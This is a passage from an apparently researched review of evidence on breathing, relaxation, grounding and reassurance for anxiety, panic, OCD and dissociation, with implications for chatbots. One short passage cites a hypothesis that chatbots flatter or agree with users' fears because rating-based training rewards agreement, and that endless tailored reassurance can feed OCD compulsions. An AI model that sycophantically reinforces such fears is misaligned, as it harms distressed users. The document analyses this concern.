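None of these trials shows whether the slow pace matters, because the comparison groups did not do a matching exercise at a normal pace. *Effect of coherent breathing on mental health and wellbeing* (Fincham, Strauss and Cavanagh, 2023) tested this with a placebo designed for the purpose. The study recruited 400 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Half followed a recording at about 5.5 breaths a minute for ten minutes a day over four weeks. The other half followed the same instructions, in the same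 voice, at 12 breaths a minute. In both groups, each in-breath lasted as long as each out-breath, and participants knew the exercise only as "rhythmic breathing". The two groups rated it equally credible and expected about the same benefit.

Both groups improved by almost the same amount. On a scale from 0 to 42, stress fell from 15.7 to 12.7 in the slow group and from 15.6 to 12.6 in the placebo group. The groups didn't differ significantly in anxiety, depression, wellbeing or sleep either. Slow breathing did no better than the placebo even among the roughly 190 people whose stress was above the normal range at the start, so the result wasn't simply due to participants having too little stress to relieve. The trial was large enough to make an advantage of 0.35 standard deviations unlikely, but it couldn't rule out a very small one.

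One possible reason is that 12 breaths a minute was already slow for many participants. In Szulczewski's study, people averaged about 15 to 18 breaths a minute at rest, so the placebo could have slowed similar people by roughly a fifth to a third. Breathing gently through the nose, or paying attention to the breath, might also help at either speed. The exercises might also have done nothing, since people who join a study while stressed often feel better a month later anyway. The trial had no group without an exercise, so it cannot separate these explanations.

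The questionnaires also asked about the past week or two, but someone in distress wants to feel better in the next few minutes. Many participants in both groups wrote that they felt relaxed during and after a session but that the feeling did not last. Slow breathing might therefore have a short-term advantage that the trial missed. The trial also did not test the long exhale that many scripts recommend, because inhaling and exhaling took the same time.

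The two main results are consistent if following a paced breathing exercise helps somewhat and the exact pace adds little. In that case, a chatbot can reasonably offer a breathing exercise to a stressed adult who shows no sign of a more serious problem, but it has little reason to insist on six breaths a minute. Someone who feels dizzy at that pace can go back to normal breathing and probably lose little of the benefit.

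### When relaxing makes people anxious

Luberto, Cotton and McLeish (2012), in *Relaxation-induced anxiety*, cite estimates that between 17% and 53% of adults experience relaxation-induced anxiety. They asked 300 students whether they ever felt anxious during relaxing activities "like yoga, meditation, or getting a massage", and 46, about 15%, said yes. The reasons students gave included worry that they were failing to relax (one wrote, "I should feel calm but I don't"), restlessness, boredom, embarrassment and unwanted thoughts.

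Luberto and colleagues do not explain why the estimates vary so much, but differences in measurement could account for much of the variation. Their own question counts a student who once felt awkward during a massage, but might miss someone who avoids relaxing altogether. In *Validation of the Chinese Version of Relaxation Sensitivity Index*, Zhang, Luberto and colleagues (2021) asked students how often they felt *increased* anxiety, with four answers from "never or rarely" to "almost always", so the percentage affected depends on which answers count. Other researchers ask patients to rate their anxiety during each therapy session, which records reactions that people might later forget.

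The number of sessions also affects these estimates. If a person has a 5% chance of becoming anxious in any one session and the sessions are independent, the chance of becoming anxious at least once in 13 sessions is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. An estimate near the top of the published range could therefore come from a reaction that is uncommon in any one session. A chatbot developer needs to know how likely a distressed person is to get worse during one short exercise, and neither 17% nor 53% is an estimate of that.

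Students who reported generalized anxiety had about four times the odds of relaxation-induced anxiety, and those who reported asthma had more than twice the odds. These are associations in a small group with self-reported diagnoses. They are still a concern, because people who say they are anxious are the most likely to get a relaxation script and may also be among the most likely to react badly to it.

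### Three explanations

The first explanation is that people fear the bodily sensations that relaxation produces. Heavy limbs, a slower pulse or a feeling of floating can seem like signs that something is wrong, and over-breathing adds dizziness and tingling. The Relaxation Sensitivity Index, a questionnaire about fears of relaxing, includes items such as "It frightens me to focus on my breathing."

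A second explanation is fear of losing control. Letting go of tension may feel like lowering one's guard, and another statement in the questionnaire is "When I try to relax my body, I feel like I'm losing control." This fear is hard to separate from fear of sensations. When Zhang and colleagues analysed answers from Chinese students, statements about losing control and feeling vulnerable grouped with statements about the body, whereas the original English version separated physical and mental fears. Scores also changed a fair amount over two weeks, so one day's answers may not reliably show who will react badly later.

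The contrast-avoidance account starts from the observation that some people with generalized anxiety disorder find a sudden drop in mood worse than a steadily bad mood. Constant worry keeps their mood low enough that bad news can't lower it much further. Relaxing feels risky, even when the sensations are pleasant, because it makes a larger drop possible. *Avoidance of negative emotional contrast from worry and rumination* describes earlier findings that chronic worriers, unlike other people, see worry as a useful way of avoiding such a drop.

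Neuroscience News' *People with anxiety may strategically choose worrying over relaxing* describes a 2019 experiment in which Hanjoo Kim and Michelle Newman of Penn State tested this account. They recruited 32 people with generalized anxiety disorder, 34 with major depression and 30 with neither. Participants did a guided relaxation exercise, watched videos meant to cause fear or sadness, and then answered questions about how sensitive they were to abrupt changes in emotion, such as going from relaxed to frightened. Finally, they did a second relaxation exercise and reported how anxious they had felt during it.

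People with generalized anxiety disorder were more sensitive to sharp emotional changes than people with neither that disorder nor depression, and this sensitivity was associated with more anxiety during the second relaxation exercise. The pattern was similar but weaker in people with depression. This fits the contrast-avoidance account, but the researchers measured sensitivity rather than assigning it, so severe anxiety in general might have raised both scores. Participants also had a reason to be wary of the second exercise, because a distressing video had followed the first. Kim told PsyPost, in *Psychology research uncovers how relaxation can induce anxiety*, that researchers should also study the reaction in other conditions, including panic disorder.

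More than one explanation could be right, even for the same person, but they suggest different responses. Someone who fears dizziness may do better with shallower breaths and an explanation of what causes it. Someone who fears a sudden drop in mood may need repeated practice at feeling calm and then upset, which is hard to fit into a single reply.

### Whether the reaction predicts a worse outcome

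People who become anxious during relaxation can still benefit from treatment. *Relaxation-induced anxiety* (2018), which shares its main title with the student survey, reanalysed a trial in which 41 people with generalized anxiety disorder had either behaviour therapy (19 people) or cognitive behavioural therapy (22). Both treatments taught relaxation, and patients rated their relaxation-induced anxiety in almost every session. On the whole, patients improved significantly whether or not relaxation made them anxious.

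Patients whose worst reaction was milder had fewer symptoms at the end of therapy and were more likely to keep improving afterwards. A strong reaction in the last third of therapy predicted a worse result, but one early in therapy did not. Differences in how anxious patients were at the start did not explain this. It looks as if patients can get over an early reaction without losing the benefit, while those who still react strongly after many sessions gain less. But the study had only 41 patients, and it could not assign reactions at random. The strong late reactions may therefore have been a sign of a problem that was already limiting progress, rather than the cause of the worse results.

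Luberto and colleagues are more pessimistic and associate relaxation-induced anxiety with poor outcomes, such as more frequent panic attacks. The difference may come partly from the conditions treated. *Examining the Contrast Avoidance Model* (2025) takes the middle view that relaxation is an effective part of therapy for generalized anxiety disorder but may still induce anxiety in people sensitive to drops in mood.

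The patients in the reanalysis had about 13 sessions to get used to the reaction and a therapist who could explain it. A chatbot user who becomes anxious during a first attempt may conclude that they can't even relax, and never try again. It would help to tell users beforehand that some people feel worse, that this is usually temporary, and that stopping is fine, although none of these trials tested such a warning.

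### Fast breathing and long breath-holds

Vigorous breathwork deliberately produces the over-breathing that slow breathing should avoid. In the Wim Hof Method, people take about 30 to 40 fast, deep breaths and then hold their breath, often for one to three minutes. Some practitioners use longer sessions of fast breathing to reach altered states of consciousness. *High ventilation breathwork as a non-pharmacological model for inducing psychedelic-like states* treats these sessions as a possible alternative to psychedelic drugs for research and therapy.

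In *Effects of brief remote high ventilation breathwork with retention on mental health*, Fincham, Epel and colleagues (2024) tested vigorous breathwork in 200 healthy UK adults aged 18 to 39. For 20 minutes a day over three weeks, half did rounds of breathing at up to about 60 breaths a minute, with holds of 45 to 90 seconds on empty lungs. The others breathed at 15 breaths a minute with much shorter holds. Stress fell in both groups and did not differ significantly between them, but the improvement had disappeared three weeks later. *Exploring the benefits of altered states of consciousness and reduced experiential avoidance* describes randomised trials of vigorous breathwork as scarce and their results as inconsistent.

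About 9% of each group reported unpleasant short-term effects, and nobody reported lasting ones. In the fast group these included dizziness and tingling with temporary loss of the use of the fingers, a result of low carbon dioxide. But the researchers had kept out anyone with a history of:

- high or low blood pressure, or heart or breathing problems
- fainting, epilepsy or seizures
- a cerebral aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel in the brain)
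- panic disorder or panic attacks

They also excluded women who were or might be pregnant and anyone taking medication other than the contraceptive pill. The low rate of side effects therefore applies only to people outside these groups.

Even healthy people can faint if they hold their breath after breathing fast. Rising carbon dioxide normally creates the urge to breathe. Fast breathing removes much of the carbon dioxide, so a person may run low on oxygen and pass out before the urge becomes strong. Fainting on a bed may do no harm, but a person who faints in a bath or swimming pool can drown. Participants had to agree to practise only in a safe place, away from water and hard ground.

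Short pauses, such as the four-second holds in box breathing, don't carry the same risk, but a chatbot should not treat vigorous breathwork like other calming exercises. This trial excluded people who had had panic attacks or took antidepressants, and many people who ask for help with anxiety fall into one of those groups.

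## Calming exercises and reassurance in panic disorder and OCD

A breathing exercise that reliably calms someone can still become a safety behaviour and keep their fear going. The psychologist Paul Salkovskis made this argument about panic in 1991. This differs from relaxation-induced anxiety, in which the exercise itself makes the person anxious.

### How relief can keep a fear alive

People with panic disorder tend to interpret harmless signs of anxiety, such as a racing heart, as the start of a heart attack or some other catastrophe. People with OCD may fear a harmless thought. For example, a woman who has an unwanted image of stabbing her husband may take it as a sign that she will do it.

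The person then does something to prevent the disaster, such as slowing their breathing or asking for reassurance, and usually feels better. The relief makes them more likely to do it again, but even without relief they can come to believe that the behaviour protected them. Aslam, Jenkin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the effectiveness of a focused CBT training for panic disorder* that safety behaviours do not always reduce anxiety straight away. Someone who sits rigidly still through a panic attack may be terrified throughout and yet conclude that sitting still saved them.

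Calming exercises could explain why people with panic disorder don't learn from experience that panic attacks are survivable. Blakey and Abramowitz (2016), in *The effects of safety behaviors during exposure therapy for anxiety*, give the example of a patient who has survived 25 panic attacks and still has panic disorder. Salkovskis proposed that such patients count each attack as a "near miss", believing they would have died if they had not sat down and breathed slowly. Surviving therefore gives them more faith in the exercise but doesn't reduce their fear.

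Few experiments have tested whether people credit safety behaviours for keeping them safe. Powers and colleagues gave claustrophobic students a vitamin C tablet before they spent time in a small chamber. They told some students it was a sedative, some a stimulant and others a placebo. A week later, fear had returned only in the students who thought they had taken a sedative, apparently because they had less confidence in their ability to cope. But Sy and colleagues found that what claustrophobic students credited for their safety was unrelated to how well the treatment worked.

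Safety behaviours may also make a situation seem more dangerous. Gangemi and colleagues asked people to judge the danger in short written scenarios. Patients with OCD, panic disorder or social anxiety saw more danger when the scenario included a safety behaviour, even if the situation was objectively safe. People without an anxiety disorder judged danger by the objective facts. A chatbot that offers a breathing exercise whenever someone mentions a pounding heart might therefore imply that the symptom is an emergency, although nobody has tested this.

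### Learning from what happens

Patients in exposure therapy gradually give up their precautions to find out what happens without them. For panic disorder, this often includes interoceptive exposure, in which patients bring on the feared sensations themselves, for example by breathing fast until they are dizzy. The version for OCD is exposure and response prevention, in which a patient who fears contamination might touch a door handle and then not wash.

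How much fear fades during an exposure session has turned out to be a poor guide to whether the improvement will last. Psychologists used to think exposure worked mainly through this fading, which would have meant that a calming exercise might speed things up. According to a newer account, called inhibitory learning, the old fear remains but competes with a new memory of safety, which is strongest when the outcome clearly contradicts what the patient expected.

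Suppose a woman is sure she will faint if she breathes fast for a minute. If she does it and stays conscious, she has good evidence against her belief. But if she follows it with ten slow breaths that she trusts to prevent fainting, she expects to stay conscious, so she learns little when she does.

In 2013, Deacon and colleagues compared ways of using fast breathing to treat people who were afraid of the sensations of anxiety. One group breathed fast for three one-minute periods. After each, they took ten slow belly breaths while thinking "relax" and had a long rest. Another group repeated the fast breathing without the belly breaths or rests until they rated the feared outcome as only 5% likely. A week later, about two-thirds of the people who had relaxed between periods tolerated the fear less well than they had just after treatment, compared with 10% of those who had kept going. However,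 the groups differed in more than the breathing, because the second continued until its expectations changed. The participants also weren't seeking treatment.

### The case for some safety behaviours

Exposure can't help people who refuse it or drop out, so Rachman, Radomsky and Shafran (2008) argued in *Safety behaviour* for the "judicious use" of safety behaviours, especially early in treatment. A precaution might help a frightened person get close enough to what they fear to learn from it.

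Several experiments support allowing some safety behaviors during exposure. Levy and Radomsky had people touch contaminated objects with or without rubber gloves. Those with gloves were less anxious, completed more steps and found the treatment more acceptable. In a study of students who feared snakes, those with protective gear came closer during the first 15 minutes than those without it, but the two groups had done equally well by the end of the 45-minute session. Two small studies of agoraphobia, a fear of places where escape or help might be difficult, found that letting patients leave did not interfere with exposure.

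In other experiments, the drawbacks of safety behaviours appeared later. Hood and colleagues compared spider-fearful students who did exposure with and without safety behaviours. Those who used them approached the spider sooner but had lost some of their progress a week later, unlike the others. In a study of contamination fear, cleaning with a wet wipe after each contact did not make the session less effective, but some fear had returned by the follow-up.

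A 2016 meta-analysis by Meulders and colleagues was inconclusive about whether therapists should remove safety behaviours or add them. Blakey and Abramowitz think these behaviours generally interfere with exposure therapy, and advise therapists to phase them out as soon as patients are willing. Slow breathing has less benefit to offset that risk, since adding belly breathing did not make exposure to feared sensations any more acceptable to participants in two experiments by Deacon's team.

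Even supporters of the judicious use of safety behaviours expect patients to need them less as treatment goes on. A general-purpose chatbot has no plan for reducing their use, and may offer the same exercise during someone's fiftieth panic attack as during the first.

### Breathing retraining for panic disorder

Breathing retraining, which teaches patients to breathe slowly from the abdomen, has long been a common part of CBT for panic disorder. Schmidt and colleagues tested CBT with and without it in 2000. *Dismantling cognitive-behaviour therapy for panic disorder* (Pompoli, Furukawa and colleagues, 2018) cites that trial as one of several that cast doubt on whether breathing retraining adds anything to the rest of CBT.

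Pompoli and colleagues then combined 72 trials with 4,064 participants to estimate what each component of CBT contributes. Their method assumes that adding a given component multiplies the odds of recovery by the same amount, whatever else the treatment contains. If some trials compare education plus exposure with education alone, and others add breathing to one of those treatments, the method can estimate the effects of exposure and breathing separately.

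Breathing retraining had little effect on recovery and seemed to reduce dropout slightly. The best estimate for recovery was slightly negative, but the uncertainty range included a benefit. Interoceptive exposure appeared to help, while muscle relaxation significantly lowered the odds of remission.

The gap between the best and worst combinations was large, with an odds ratio of 7.69. If 30% of patients recovered with the worst combination, about 77% would recover with the best, though the uncertainty range for the odds ratio (1.75 to 33.33) means the figure could be anywhere from 43% to 93%. Breathing retraining was only one difference between the combinations. The best one included face-to-face sessions, interoceptive exposure and work on frightening beliefs, while the worst had none of these and included breathing retraining, muscle relaxation and virtual-reality exposure.

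These results don't show that breathing exercises harm people with panic disorder. Pompoli and colleagues note that even the weaker components, apart from virtual reality on one measure, did better than a waiting list. They suggest weaker components may simply take up time that patients could spend on more effective ones. They found no sign that breathing retraining undermined exposure, but had too little data to rule it out. They measured recovery at about three months, which might be too soon to see a fear return.

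Blakey and Abramowitz cite more direct evidence from a study of 268 people with panic disorder and agoraphobia. Those who used safety behaviours during exposure, including relaxation, had poorer outcomes. The most frightened patients may have used these behaviours most, so the study doesn't show that the behaviours caused the poorer outcomes.

Aslam and colleagues tested a short form of CBT that helps patients challenge catastrophic beliefs and give up safety behaviours. Among 46 patients in England's public health service, 73% recovered with this treatment and 35% with the usual guided self-help or online CBT. Patients who still relied heavily on safety behaviours at the end had improved less. The behaviours may have limited their improvement, or people who are still panicking may have more reason to use them.

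### Breathing training guided by carbon dioxide

Alicia Meuret and colleagues developed the breathing training program with the best results. Patients learn not to over-breathe by using a capnometer, which measures the carbon dioxide they breathe out. *Breathwork Interventions for Adults with Clinically Diagnosed Anxiety Disorders* describes a 2008 trial in which 20 patients had the training and 17 were on a waiting list. Over four weeks, patients had five sessions and practised at home for 17 minutes twice a day. Recorded tones slowed their breathing from 13 breaths a minute in the first week to six in the last, while they tried to keep their carbon dioxide in the normal range.

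*Real-world outcomes of an innovative digital therapeutic for treatment of panic disorder* reports that 93% of patients had responded a year later, meaning that their panic severity had fallen by at least 40%. In a later study, *A Multisite Benchmarking Trial of Capnometry Guided Respiratory Intervention for Panic Disorder*, Tolin, McGrath and colleagues (2017) tested an adapted version at four clinics. After a year, 82% of those who completed it had responded. These rates are impressive, but the 82% excludes dropouts, and comparing the training with a waiting list doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the breathing itself. The *Canadian clinical practice guidelines for the management of anxiety* cite a tougher comparison, in which the training reduced panic as much as cognitive training did.

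It is less clear that patients improve because their carbon dioxide is corrected. *Changes in respiration mediate changes in fear of bodily sensations* (2009) found that, among 35 patients, changes in carbon dioxide partly accounted for the later fall in their fear of bodily sensations. But *Opposing breathing therapies for panic disorder* (2012) reports a trial that randomly assigned patients to training that either raised or lowered their carbon dioxide, and both methods reduced the severity of panic disorder. The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the 2009 finding. Tolin and colleagues also found that patients who began with normal carbon dioxide benefited as much as those who began with low levels.

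Both kinds of training may have helped partly by acting as exposure. Either can bring on sensations these patients fear, such as dizziness or shortness of breath, and the patients may have learned that the sensations were harmless. Regular practice, an explanation of the symptoms and help from a clinician could also account for the benefit.

Breathing training can help people with panic disorder, so a blanket warning against it isn't justified. But the program's success doesn't refute the safety-behaviour argument, because practising twice a day with a clinician's guidance is very different from using an exercise as an emergency measure whenever panic begins.

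### Reassurance in OCD

In OCD, an action becomes a compulsion because of the purpose it serves. Someone might slow their breathing to cancel a violent thought, or name five objects and start again because the third one didn't feel right. The relief is brief, the doubt returns, and the person has to repeat the ritual.

Reassurance works in much the same way. Suppose a woman feels a bump while driving home and asks a chatbot whether she could have hit someone without noticing. The chatbot says she would probably have heard or felt a heavy impact, and suggests checking the car for damage. This answer is reasonable and would be enough for most people.

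Ten minutes later, she writes that the car is undamaged, but the radio was on, and she asks whether she could have missed the sound. The chatbot tells her that she would still have felt the impact. She asks whether someone could hit a pedestrian and forget it. The chatbot says this is very unlikely and suggests a breathing exercise. She does the exercise and feels calmer, but then worries that she is calm only because she is a bad person, so she asks again whether she hit anyone. The chatbot gives another kind answer, and she asks a fifth time, this time whether it is completely certain.

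Each answer is sensible on its own, but by getting one every time, she learns to treat each new doubt as something she must resolve. She never finds out that the urge to ask would probably pass if she left the question unanswered. By the fifth time she asks, the chatbot could gently point out that the relief hasn't lasted and ask whether other worries follow the same pattern. It could also suggest waiting before asking again, and mention that exposure and response prevention is an effective treatment for OCD.

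Researchers have not tested that reply, and repeated questions alone are weak evidence of OCD. A parent might ask five times about a baby's fever because the symptoms keep changing. And if the woman starts a new chat each time, a chatbot without access to the earlier ones can't detect the repetition.

### Reports of reassurance-seeking with chatbots

The International OCD Foundation's *Digital reassurance seeking in OCD* (2026) gives the example of people finding creative ways to ask ChatGPT whether they might have spread a virus. It cites a 2025 study suggesting that people turn to the internet for reassurance when they feel ashamed or fear judgment, and to other people when they want emotional support.

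*Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) analysed 100 posts mentioning AI in a Reddit community for people with OCD. In 31 of them, people described compulsively seeking reassurance from AI, confessing to it or asking it to make decisions. One person thought their friends believed they were getting better, when they had only started sending their worries to ChatGPT. Another found it harder to resist than Google because it could address the exact details of a fear.

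Some of the effects were good. One person wrote that AI reassurance always got them out of a spiral, and another reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering their reassurance questions. Because Barkhuff chose the posts by keyword and classified them alone, 31% is not an estimate of how common the problem is. None of the three types of compulsion was a breathing or grounding exercise, so the idea that those exercises become compulsions in OCD rests more on theory than on reports from users.

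In Sheppard Pratt's *ChatOCD*, a therapist at the US psychiatric hospital says clients bring up ChatGPT in sessions. The therapist describes using AI to compare pillows as useful, but using it to check obsessively on their own child's sleep as a compulsion. A writer in *Prospect* kept returning to ChatGPT despite knowing that seeking reassurance online was a harmful compulsion.

Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, explain why reassurance from chatbots might be worse than reassurance from relatives. Relatives get tired, hesitate or refuse, which leaves the person to cope with some uncertainty. A chatbot can answer immediately, as often as the person asks, and tailor each answer to the exact fear. It may also go along with the fear, because training on human ratings can reward agreement.

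Zaboski and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that no study has tested whether reassurance from AI weakens the learning that exposure depends on. The best support comes from research on families. When relatives answer repeated questions or take part in rituals, symptoms often get worse and treatment tends to work less well. But cause and effect may run in both directions, with severe OCD also leading relatives to give more reassurance.

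Refusing to answer also has risks. Someone who is ashamed of an unwanted thought may take a refusal as proof that the thought is dangerous, just as they might if given a helpline number. One person in Barkhuff's sample asked AI for reassurance because they were afraid they might otherwise hurt themselves. In that situation, safety matters more than avoiding reassurance.

### When the exercise becomes an escape

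Slow breathing and grounding are relatively contraindicated for people with panic disorder or OCD when they use them repeatedly to escape a harmless sensation or thought. The evidence does not rule these exercises out for everyone with either disorder, and a brief exercise may help someone begin to face a fear. Chatbots should be more cautious about repeated reassurance than about breathing exercises, because seeking reassurance about the same obsession is a common compulsion, though it is usually fine to give a factual answer the first time.

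The purpose of the exercise matters more than its form. Aslam and colleagues distinguish safety behaviours from "approach-supporting" behaviours, which help people face a feared situation without being meant to prevent a catastrophe. Dunning, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *When Attempts to Help Backfire*, describe four signs that coping has become a way of seeking safety:

- it stops the person from finding out whether the fear is true
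- it takes up too much attention
- the person credits it with keeping them safe
- they use it excessively or rigidly

A chatbot can't observe most of these signs, but it can ask someone who relies on a breathing exercise what they think would happen without it. If a man who uses one on the bus says the ride would be less comfortable, he can probably keep using it. If he says he would faint or die, and a doctor has ruled out a physical cause, the exercise may get him through the ride but leave him just as afraid of the next one.

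## Sensory grounding and body-focused attention in trauma and dissociation

For decades, therapists have taught grounding to people who dissociate, but researchers have hardly tested it on them. Trials in panic disorder could compare treatments with and without breathing retraining. A similar trial of grounding would be harder to design because clinicians don't agree on which exercises the word covers.

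### What counts as grounding

Therapists often use sensory grounding to interrupt dissociation. Suppose a woman is describing an assault to her therapist when she stops answering and stares at the floor. The therapist might ask her what colour the curtains are and have her press her palms against the arms of the chair. This is meant to draw her attention from the memory back to the room, where nobody is hurting her.

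Alexander Lowen, one of the first body psychotherapists, used "grounding" in an earlier sense, to mean a person's physical and emotional contact with the ground, through which he believed they discharged energy. Shuper Engelhard, Pitluk and Elboim-Gabyzon (2021) follow that tradition in *Grounding the Connection Between Psyche and Soma*. They filmed 43 adults moving around a room for ten minutes and rated how they placed their feet, tensed their muscles and made eye contact. They also cite a few experiments in which body exercises, such as pushing the feet against the floor, relieved depression more than conventional therapy alone. *The 5-4-3-2-1 Grounding Technique*, a guide on the meditation website Declutter The Mind, cites research of that kind to support naming things you can see and hear, which has little in common with those body exercises except the name.

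"Grounding" can also mean "earthing", the unrelated practice of walking barefoot or sleeping on a conductive sheet in the belief that electrical contact with the earth improves health.

Mental health organisations classify grounding techniques differently. *Finding relief through grounding techniques*, from the Australian crisis service Lifeline, defines grounding as any activity that shifts a person's focus to the present and away from what is distressing them, and gives box breathing as an example. Cleveland Clinic's *A Step-by-Step Look at the 5-4-3-2-1 Grounding Technique* (2026) calls 5-4-3-2-1 a mindfulness exercise.

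Grounding, distraction and mindfulness differ in where the person's attention goes. Distraction can direct it to anything, such as reciting the names of animals. Grounding directs it to the person's surroundings. In mindfulness, the person observes whatever is there without trying to change it, and that can include the distress itself. Someone with a tight chest might look at the bookshelf during a grounding exercise but study the tightness during a mindfulness exercise.

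### How 5-4-3-2-1 might work

In Cleveland Clinic's version, a person counts down through sight, touch, hearing, smell and taste. The clinic advises noticing details, such as a backpack being green and blue, with silver zips, and leaning against a chair. Melissa Young, a doctor there, says that nobody has to reach the exact count. Declutter The Mind's version puts hearing before touch and adds a slow breath at the start and end.

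The usual explanation of grounding is that attention is limited. Worry is mostly about the future or the past, so someone absorbed in the texture of a paper napkin has less attention left for it. But people can list objects aloud while their hearts are pounding, so Declutter The Mind overstates the effect when it claims that you can't panic about tomorrow's meeting while accurately describing your chair.

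*Building an Operational Definition of Grounding* (Hammond and Brown, 2025) combines older theories of trauma into a more specific explanation for dissociation. Overwhelming emotion narrows attention to what is happening inside the person, until they lose track of where they are. Memory and reasoning become hard to use, but the senses usually keep working, so the person can still notice a sound or a cold surface.

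If this is right, the 5-4-3-2-1 exercise may be a poor choice for severe dissociation. Reading instructions, choosing objects and keeping count all use the abilities that dissociation is thought to disrupt. Hammond and Brown advise therapists to go back to simple sensations, such as running cold water over the hands, if a patient is incoherent or unfocused. A person typing to a chatbot can still read and write, but may be close to losing track of the conversation.

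These explanations lead to different predictions. If grounding is only distraction, naming five animals should help as much as naming five objects in the room. If it works by reminding people where they are, naming the objects should help more, at least during a flashback. If the benefit comes mainly from slow breathing, neither list should make much difference.

### A review that found no efficacy studies

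Hammond and Brown searched the PubMed and ProQuest databases, most recently in November 2024. They looked for works on grounding techniques, strategies, exercises or skills that also mentioned dissociation, depersonalization (feeling detached from oneself), derealization (feeling that the surroundings are unreal) or emotion dysregulation. The search returned 1,894 results. Removing duplicates left 326, of which 19 met the inclusion criteria. The paper gives the final number as 18 in places, but it lists 14 journal articles, four book chapters and a dissertation, which makes 19.

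Of the 19 sources, four defined grounding, three described it and 12 mentioned it only in passing. Many were case studies or theoretical papers, and none tested whether grounding works. The International Society for the Study of Trauma and Dissociation mentions grounding nine times in its treatment guidelines, and the American Psychological Association mentions it once in its PTSD guideline, but neither explains what it is or how to do it.

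Hammond and Brown attribute the lack of efficacy studies mainly to the lack of an agreed, measurable definition of grounding, but this can't be the whole explanation. Researchers could test a single short exercise, such as 5-4-3-2-1, without agreeing on what counts as grounding. A shared definition would matter more for combining the results of several trials. Practical obstacles seem at least as important. It is hard to time a study session to coincide with a dissociative episode, and few therapists would want to withhold help from a patient who is having one.

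One proposed definition of grounding covers techniques that use one or more of the five senses to bring a person back to "a state of physiological equilibrium", and excludes mindfulness and purely mental techniques. Under this definition, researchers could judge success by changes in heart rate or brain waves. But bodily measures can mislead, as heart-rate variability does with slow breathing, and grounding that includes slow breaths would probably have the same problem.

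Some people who dissociate are highly aroused, with a racing heart and a strong sense of threat, while others are under-aroused, numb and withdrawn. Hammond and Brown found that writers on grounding did not distinguish between techniques for these two states. A chatbot that offers grounding to calm someone down treats them as too aroused, which may be wrong if they have written that they can't feel anything.

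Hammond and Brown did not include anxiety in their search terms. This matters for chatbots because the review could easily have missed a trial of grounding in people who were anxious but did not dissociate.

### Trials in anxious people

The closest thing to a proper test is *The Immediate Impact of App-Based Psychotherapeutic Exercises on Anxiety* (Sandkühler, Kahl and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited US adults online who were feeling quite anxious at that moment, and randomly assigned each person to one of 12 exercises from the Mind Ease app, to reading about anxiety, or to carrying on as usual for seven minutes. They analysed results from 1,092 people.

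One of the exercises, "dropping anchor", resembles 5-4-3-2-1. Participants noticed sounds, then sensations in the body, then visual details, but did not count or name anything. On a scale from 20 to 80, anxiety fell by 6.5 points more in the 72 people who did this than in those who carried on as usual. The participants started at about 61, and some researchers put the threshold for clinically significant anxiety at 40, so most were probably still anxious afterwards.

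Sandkühler and colleagues report this as an effect of 1.0 standard deviations. That figure can't be compared with the 0.32 that a meta-analysis found for breathing exercises, because Sandkühler's team divided by the spread in how much people's anxiety changed over a few minutes, not by the spread in anxiety between people. A fairer comparison is within the trial, where deep belly breathing lowered anxiety by 3.0 points more than carrying on as usual did.

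The trial measured anxiety only before and right after the exercise, so nobody knows how long the relief lasted. Participants who did an exercise probably also expected more benefit than those who didn't. The researchers' affiliations included Mind Ease Labs, the company behind the app. The published description of the participants does not include trauma history or dissociation. The result is a good reason to offer grounding to an anxious adult, but it is weak evidence that grounding helps someone having a flashback.

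Other tests of grounding are weaker. Declutter The Mind describes a 2025 study by Lim and colleagues of nursing students with test anxiety. The share with high anxiety fell from 23% to 4% after they used the five-senses exercise, but the study had no control group, and test anxiety rises and falls with the timing of exams. Akhdaani's (2026) undergraduate thesis, on 90 final-year nursing students in Indonesia, included a control group. Anxiety fell significantly only in the treated group, but those students had also learned positive self-talk, which may have produced some or all of the improvement.

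### Programs for dissociative disorders

Researchers have tested grounding in people with dissociative disorders as part of whole programs. The most severe of these disorders is dissociative identity disorder, in which a person experiences two or more distinct identities and has gaps in memory. The Treatment of Patients with Dissociative Disorders (TOP DD) network has followed such patients through treatment in a series of studies, which *Complex PTSD and borderline personality disorder* describes as an attempt to fill gaps in the research. The network's online educational program, Finding Solid Ground, teaches patients to manage symptoms and stay safe while they continue seeing their own therapist.

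*Group treatment for complex dissociative disorders* (Bækkelund, Ulvenes and colleagues, 2022) summarises a study of an early version of the treatment with 111 patients. Their dissociation, PTSD symptoms and self-destructive behaviour decreased over two years, and those who dissociated most at the start improved most. But the study had no control group, and people who enter a study at their worst tend to improve anyway.

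In a later randomised trial, *A Randomized Controlled Trial Assists Individuals With Complex Trauma and Dissociation*, Brand, Schielke and colleagues (2025) gave 291 outpatients either immediate access to Finding Solid Ground or a place on a six-month waiting list. More than half had dissociative identity disorder, and most of the others had a related disorder, the dissociative form of PTSD or complex PTSD, which can follow prolonged trauma. Unlike most of the chatbot trials, this one did not exclude people who were suicidal, harmed themselves or had recently been in hospital.

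The results below are average scores from the interim report, and higher scores are worse.

| Measure | Program: start | Program: 6 months | Waiting list: start | Waiting list: 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty regulating emotions | 125.5 | 107.2 | 126.6 | 122.9 |
| PTSD symptoms | 56.9 | 48.4 | 57.3 | 56.5 |
| Dissociation | 44.0 | 39.0 | 44.0 | 42.9 |

The program group improved significantly more than the waiting list in emotion regulation, PTSD symptoms, self-compassion and everyday coping. But Brand and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how dissociation changed, even though grounding is mainly meant to interrupt dissociation. The questionnaire measures how much of the time people have dissociative experiences, so it could miss the benefit of a skill that shortens episodes without preventing them.

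The six-month averages come from about half of the people who entered the trial, partly because many had not yet reached that point. At 12 months, 87 of the 178 people due to complete the survey had done so. The improvements by then were large, but both groups had used the program, so there was no untreated group for comparison. People who were getting better may also have been more willing to answer.

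Only three of the program's 30 topics are about grounding. The others include separating the past from the present, getting through crises, self-compassion, trauma-based thoughts and unsafe behaviour. Participants completed an average of 12.8 topics in their first six months. The grounding topics come first, so most participants probably completed them, but they had usually completed many others too.

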